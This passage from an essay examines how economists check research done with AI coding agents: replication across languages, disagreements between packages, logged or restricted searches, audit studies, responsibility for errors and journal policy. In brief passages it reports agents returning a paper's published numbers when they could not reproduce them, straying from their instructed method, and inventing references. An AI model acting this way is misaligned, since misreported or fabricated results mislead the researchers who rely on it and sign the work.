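What the second agent sees determines how much the versions share. Referee 2 reads the author's code, so it can easily copy a misreading along with the analysis. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) reports more direct copying in an earlier benchmark, where agents with access to a paper sometimes returned its published numbers when missing materials prevented them from reproducing the results. An agent that received only the raw data and the written estimand would give a more independent answer.

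Cunningham also limits the method to deterministic code, such as merges and ordinary regressions. Bootstrapped standard errors depend on random draws, which differ between languages.

### When packages disagree

Referee 2 requires point estimates to match to at least six decimal places. Cunningham's audit shows that this is too strict for the estimator he uses most. Even without covariates, the six packages' estimates differed by up to 0.0017, which Referee 2 would have flagged. Cunningham describes this as agreement to within rounding, which isn't quite right.

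The larger gaps with covariates came partly from the badly scaled population trend. Cunningham attributes the rest to near-separation, where the covariates almost perfectly predict which municipalities adopted. In a message that the statistician Andrew Gelman posted as *He fit the same statistical models with three different software* (2026), Cunningham wrote that some packages then stop, some pass on garbage results, and some drop the covariates the user specified. The Stata package `csdid` instead searches for weights that make the two groups' covariates match exactly, which can require very large weights on a few municipalities.

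Standardizing the covariates removed the zeros but not the near-separation, because an extreme municipality is still extreme after rescaling. In the specifications with one to three covariates including the population trend, the packages' results differed more after standardizing.

Cunningham draws three rules from this: report the package and its version, standardize covariates before estimating, and first run the model without covariates to confirm that the packages agree. In June he wrote that `did` standardizes covariates itself, but the version he tested in March evidently did not. A version number would show whether the package had changed or he had misremembered.

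None of the three rules covers near-separation. Cunningham went beyond them in June by switching to regression adjustment, which doesn't use adoption probabilities, because his cohorts were too small to estimate those probabilities. The drawback is that regression extrapolates to units with no close match.

So a mismatch between languages doesn't necessarily mean an agent made a mistake. A researcher who assumed it did could spend hours looking for a bug in correct scripts, or keep changing them until the numbers matched.

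### Recording or restricting the search

Referee 2 audits the finished project, so it can pass a sound analysis that an agent picked for its result. Detecting that requires knowing what else the agent tried. Claude Code keeps session logs automatically, so *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026) is too pessimistic about it in arguing that AI-assisted work leaves no auditable record by default. In *Claude Code 50*, Cunningham worries that journals couldn't rely on logs that researchers submit, because the logs are "fairly easy to clip". A researcher could delete the file from an unwelcome session and submit the rest. Researchers can still use the logs to check what their own agents did.

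Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, describes a setup that logs every attempt an AI agent makes, including the failures. The agent may edit only one script, which a locked program runs on fixed data and scores. Shin used this setup to look for better ways of combining 23 forecasts of economic growth in the euro area. Across three searches, the agent made 661 attempts and found methods whose errors were 14%, 49% and 19% smaller than those of a simple average.

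Shin then scored each winning method once on data from 2017 to 2025, which he had assembled only after the searches ended. Two still beat the simple average, by 5% and 19%, and the third did 9% worse. With only 36 quarters of new data, even the two gains were not statistically significant. According to the log, the agents also strayed from the method they were supposed to tune, partly because he had instructed them not to combine it with others but had also encouraged "more radical approaches".

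This design suits forecasts because researchers eventually learn the true growth figure, whereas they never learn the true effect of a minimum wage. A researcher estimating such an effect could still set aside half of the data and run the chosen specification on it once. That would expose a result that arose by chance, but not a bias present in both halves. The log also cannot reveal an entire search that the researcher never mentions.

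Gao and Xiao (2026), in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, restrict the search instead. Their agents re-examined 324 finance papers. The agents that rebuilt the data were not allowed to regress any outcome on the treatment. Another agent fixed a list of defensible specifications, typically about 190 per paper, before any agent had estimated the alternatives. They then report the share of specifications that support the paper's claim, rather than a single chosen result. Among claims of a positive or negative effect, on average only 25% of specifications had the published sign and a p-value below 0.10.

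This design would probably have prevented much of what happened in wave 2 of the minimum-wage experiment. Its rules give the agent grounds to reject two-way fixed effects when places adopt a policy at different dates, and they exclude specifications that change what the estimate measures. An agent still decides which choices are defensible, but that judgment seems to affect the results only modestly. In the papers where the agent had excluded some of the authors' own choices, restoring them raised the average support from 23% to 26%.

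### How good are agents at auditing?

Gao and Xiao's project, which used Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, also offers evidence on current models. In the first round, separate agents found 67 critical and 371 serious problems in the scripts that other agents had written to estimate the specifications. After repairs, no critical problems remained open, but 108 serious ones did, in 69 papers. A second agent clearly catches many problems, but we can't tell from these counts how many both agents missed.

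Measuring that requires known errors. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team seven hours to reproduce a published result and look for coding errors.

| Team | Reproduced the result | Major errors found, on average |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 94% | 1.70 |
| People using ChatGPT | 91% | 0.74 |
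| ChatGPT leading | 37% | 0.23 |

The events took place in 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the bottom row is weak evidence about today's agents. The middle row is more troubling, because those teams could read everything the human-only teams could and still found fewer than half as many major errors. Human auditors are not a gold standard either, since the average team across all three groups missed about 85% of the known errors.

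Zhu and colleagues describe a study of rural health insurance in China that compared rural residents with urban ones. A test showed that parallel trends had clearly failed before the policy began. Early AI reviews understated this problem and suggested restricting the sample to fix it. Later reviews treated it as fatal, and the person in charge refused to approve the study.

Their results also bear on Cunningham's view that agents make more mistakes in reasoning than in code. Of the 72 failed runs without safeguards, the reviewers attributed only one mainly to data processing or code. They attributed 15 to the research design, 17 to questions the data could not answer, 18 to misinterpreted results and 21 to invented references or facts. The reviewers were judging finished studies, so they may have missed silent coding errors. Even so, the pattern suggests that replication in several languages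 targets one of the less common problems.

### Which check catches which failure

| Failure | Check most likely to catch it | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| A bug specific to one language | Replication in R, Stata and Python | A bug that every version shares |
| Zeros or extreme weights from a package | Cohort counts, standardized covariates and a second package | Packages that fail in the same way |
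| An agent's misreading of the question | A written estimand and a reader who knows the method | A misreading that the researcher shares |
| A change of estimand after a hint | A pre-registered estimand | Choices that the plan leaves open |
| Drift in the sample | Cohort counts on every run, with code attached to each table | Changes that leave the counts the same |
| A sound analysis chosen for its result | A complete search record, a holdout or a full set of specifications | A search that the researcher leaves out |
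| Invented data | A fresh download from the original source | Errors in the source itself |

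## Who is responsible, and why researchers may check too little

Cunningham holds researchers responsible for everything their agents do. In *Claude Code 53*, in June 2026, he wrote that Claude won't suffer for its errors, but "we will get into trouble". In April he had applied this even to details that economists often leave vague in their own work, such as the estimand. On that view, a researcher whose agent replaced a yes-or-no minimum wage variable with one measured in dollars is responsible for the change even if she never asked for it.

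Cunningham calls this a principal-agent problem, the term economists use for the trouble that arises when one party acts on behalf of another. An employer can make a careless employee more careful by tying pay to results. Claude has no salary or reputation to lose, so the researcher has to be the one with an incentive to be careful.

Cunningham advises researchers to accept no errors in a paper they sign, whoever wrote the code. He also predicts that researchers will adopt AI agents quickly, because the gains are too large to give up, and that the profession will punish them severely for the agents' errors. His advice could be right even if these predictions are wrong.

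Someone can also be responsible for a mistake without being much to blame. An economist whose software returned zeros without a warning owes her readers a correction, but she may have been as careful as anyone could reasonably expect.

### Why the cheapest paper uses almost no human time

Cunningham's reason for expecting too little checking comes from the economics of production. In *Claude Code Changed How I Work (Part 2)*, from December 2025, he describes research output with AI as

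$$Q = aH + bM$$

where $H$ is human time, $M$ is machine time, and $a$ and $b$ are the output from an hour of each. Before AI, no amount of computer time could produce a paper without a person. In this formula either input can fully replace the other.

Suppose a paper takes either 400 hours of a researcher's time at $50 an hour or 10 hours of an agent's time at $5 an hour. The researcher's work would cost $20,000 and the agent's would cost $50. Any mixture of the two costs more than $50 (an even split costs $10,025), so the cheapest choice is to use no human time.

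The economist Jason Furman has come close to this. His *AI-Generated Economics Papers* (2026) presents five papers by Claude, made with a system that needs only a topic, often a single line. One is 65 pages long and finds no detectable change in household electricity prices in the six years after a county's first data center opened. The system writes an analysis plan before it has results and checks every number against its source, but Furman warns that nobody has verified the papers and that they may contain mistakes.

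In Cunningham's formula, a paper counts as output whether or not it is correct. If it counted only after an expert had spent 40 hours checking it, the cheapest way to produce one would take 40 hours of human time. So whether researchers check too little depends on whether anyone insists on the check.

Cunningham says that the last thing he wants to do is read someone else's code line by line, and that people who wanted to spend their time that way wouldn't be using agents. Competition also discourages checking. In *Claude Code 27*, he describes the race to submit more papers as a prisoner's dilemma: each researcher gains by submitting more, but nearly everyone ends up worse off. Someone who spends a month checking one paper falls behind a rival who submits three unchecked ones, unless somebody finds the rival's errors.

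### Expertise also takes time

Checking takes expertise as well as time. Cunningham argues that people acquire expertise by spending time and attention on a subject, and that it decays when they stop. An AI agent lets a researcher produce a paper without spending that time. This seems to save time on each paper, but the researcher gradually becomes less able to judge the next one. He warns of a "danger zone" in which people spend so little time that output falls below its level before AI.

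The formula produces that result only if we also assume that machine output loses much of its value when nobody can tell whether it is right. Without that assumption, a researcher who works fewer hours could just buy more machine time.

That assumption is plausible. When Claude ignored the gap between two groups before a policy, it presented the wrong answer as confidently as a correct one, so Cunningham couldn't detect the error from its tone. He caught it because he knew that two estimators should have given matching results. This is why he thinks knowledge of econometrics is worth more with agents than without them. It is certainly worth more to readers, but whether it helps the researcher's career depends again on whether anyone notices errors.

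Cunningham has less evidence that expertise decays. He relies mostly on economic theory and his own experience, and he has not measured whether economists who use agents get worse at spotting mistakes. In December he had suggested that agents might preserve attention better than copying code from a chatbot, because agents need supervision. A researcher who carefully audits several analyses a week might stay good at spotting mistakes.

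The risk seems greater for students, who can't supervise AI when it uses methods they never learned. According to Personal Learnings, Cunningham bans AI in his courses. In one course, students calculate regression coefficients by hand in a spreadsheet and check them against R.

### More papers, possibly more errors

Agents could make each paper more reliable and still increase the total number of errors, as Cunningham argued in July 2026 in the 56th essay of his series. The total is the error rate times the number of papers:

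$$E = e \times Q$$

If 10% of 100 papers contain an error, there are 10 flawed papers. If agents cut the rate to 5% but researchers write 300 papers, there are 15. The total stays the same when

$$\frac{Q_1}{Q_0} = \frac{e_0}{e_1}$$

where 0 marks the period before agents and 1 the period after. Halving the error rate therefore makes up for a doubling of output. In *Claude Code 27*, Cunningham considered a fivefold increase in submissions to economics journals. To offset that, the error rate would have to fall from 10% to 2%.

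So far output seems to have grown much less than that. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a trial that gave two months of Claude Code to 400 randomly chosen social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents. Over six months, the recipients began 14% more empirical projects than the control group but did not submit or post more papers. If finished papers eventually rose by 14%, an error rate of 10% would only have to fall to about 8.8% to keep the total number of errors constant.

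Six months is short for social science, though, and many of those projects may still become papers. The offer also changed behavior only modestly. Of the researchers who received it, 42% used AI for analysis, compared with 35% of the control group, so the effect on people who changed how they worked could be much larger than the average.

The economist Joshua Gans had predicted something like this in a reply to Cunningham. Gans spent a year trying to produce papers much faster with AI and concluded that he couldn't. Researchers still have to choose which ideas to pursue and understand the results well enough to explain them. As some tasks become trivial, he expects journals to raise their standards and researchers to spend the saved time on other tasks, so a paper will take as long as before.

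Gans also thinks experienced economists can easily recognize work that lacks human judgment. They may easily spot a dull question or a muddled model, but a paper with a silent error looks normal.

*Fighting Fire with Fire* shows that submissions are already growing at *Organization Science* and another top journal in its field, but these figures don't measure errors.

The total number of errors also matters less for journals than for working papers. Cunningham counts roughly 3,800 publication slots a year in 87 economics journals and assumes that number is fixed. If so, halving the error rate among published papers would halve the number of flawed papers in journals, however many manuscripts researchers wrote. The extra errors would accumulate in working papers. But overload could make journals worse at choosing papers. *Fighting Fire with Fire* argues that a journal near its capacity faces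 pressure either to accept longer delays or to relax its standards.

### Checking is getting cheaper too

Cunningham's argument is weaker if agents also reduce the effort of verification, and for some kinds of checking they clearly do. In a test described in *Editorial screening when science is cheap*, Claude Code reproduced a study's baseline results in 14 minutes. The human benchmark was 40 hours, the time taken by the fastest reanalysis in a project covering 41 papers. Claude Code was about 170 times faster, although this comes from a single trial.

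Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, worked on a far larger scale. They had a language model rerun the published code and data behind 4,452 articles in five economics journals, which few people would have attempted by hand. For 3,460 of the articles (78%), the model flagged discrepancies in the article or its appendices.

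But the count combines typing mistakes with wrong conclusions, so somebody still has to judge the flags. At an hour per article, that would take one person more than a year and a half of full-time work. Agents have made it much easier to confirm that a number comes from a script, but deciding whether the script answers the question still takes an expert.

### Becker's argument for severe punishment

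Cunningham bases his prediction of harsh penalties on a 1968 article by the economist Gary Becker about crime and punishment. A simple version of Becker's argument sets the penalty at the harm divided by the probability of detection:

$$\text{penalty} = \frac{\text{harm}}{p}$$

If an error does $10,000 of harm and readers catch half of such errors, a penalty of $20,000 makes the average cost to the author equal to the harm. If readers catch only 5%, the penalty has to be $200,000. Cunningham thinks errors will become harder to detect as people lose the skill to spot them. He therefore expects the profession to permanently destroy the reputations of the researchers it catches.

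A $200,000 penalty for errors would give researchers a strong reason to check before they publish, but also a strong reason to hide any errors they find afterwards. An author who finds her own error can report it and lose $200,000, or stay silent and face a 5% chance of losing it, an average cost of $10,000. Most people would stay silent. Readers would then lose corrections from the person who knows the work best, and errors would be even less likely to be detected. To make reporting worthwhile, the profession would have to charge less than $10,000 for an error that the author reports.

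Cunningham's own conduct is a good argument for leniency. In March 2026 he wrote that AI-written papers showed signs of p-hacking. Three days later he publicly withdrew the claim, after a reader's question led him to discover that rounded numbers had created the pattern. Under the regime he predicts, he would have had good reason to ignore the question.

Cunningham sees other remedies besides fear. In July he compared the problem to road safety, where stop signs and roundabouts also prevent accidents.

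### Disclosure rules and the power of publishers

Cunningham's view of responsibility matches the existing rules of academic publishing. In 2023 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors and the Committee on Publication Ethics issued guidelines that bar AI from authorship and require researchers to declare its use. Springer Nature, Elsevier and Wiley have added rules on acceptable use and on who answers for the content. PubTech Radar quotes the code of conduct of arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before peer review. The code makes each author fully responsible for a paper, so even a coauthor who never opened the folder in which the agent worked is responsible.

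Disclosure works much less well. He and Bu (2026), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-Assisted Academic Writing*, examined 5,114 journals and more than 5.2 million papers. About 70% of the journals had adopted AI policies, mostly requiring disclosure, but the use of AI writing tools had grown about as much in those journals as in the rest. According to The Scientist's *AI policies fail to reduce undisclosed AI use*, they found that the disclosure rate rose only from about 0.1% in 2023 to 0.43% in early 2025. They looked for AI in the writing, but an agent that ran the regressions may leave no trace there, so undisclosed use of AI for analysis is probably even harder to find.

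Cunningham thinks breaking these rules could still have very serious consequences. In a May 2026 essay, which Personal Learnings summarizes, he estimates that Elsevier and Wiley together publish about 61% of economics journals. He puts the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage market shares, at about 2,430, close to that of a market with four equal-sized publishers. A researcher who violated a dominant publisher's policy could lose access to much of the market, and so could her coauthors. He compares this to being banned by Match Group, which owns several of the largest dating apps.

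The comparison holds only if publishers ban authors from all their journals at once, and the 61% applies only if both publishers do so. The American Economic Association also publishes its own journals, including the *American Economic Review*. Still, the risk to coauthors is a good reason to be open with them, and Cunningham has committed to disclosing his own use of AI.

### Code at submission

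An editor can learn from a disclosure statement that a researcher used an agent, but not whether the results are right. In *Claude Code 32*, Cunningham asks journals to require a repository of runnable code at submission. The *American Economic Review* requires code only at acceptance, after editors and referees have done most of their work. Kustov, in *Academics Need to Wake Up on AI, Part III*, also wants automated reproducibility checks at submission and calls them cheap and overdue.

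The proposal is part of a plan for handling more papers with the same number of referees. Suppose a journal sends 50 of every 100 submissions to referees, and they can't take on more. The editor then has to reject 75% without review if submissions double, and 90% if they rise fivefold. Cunningham suggests that a language model could prepare a report for the editor in five minutes instead of thirty. He would also raise submission fees, with lower rates for junior researchers and those in developing countries.

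Submitting code with the paper is the most useful of these ideas for catching errors. An editor could discover within minutes that no script produces a table or that a package returned zeros, before a referee spent days on the paper. This would be harder with confidential tax or health records, because the journal might receive the code but not the data needed to run it.
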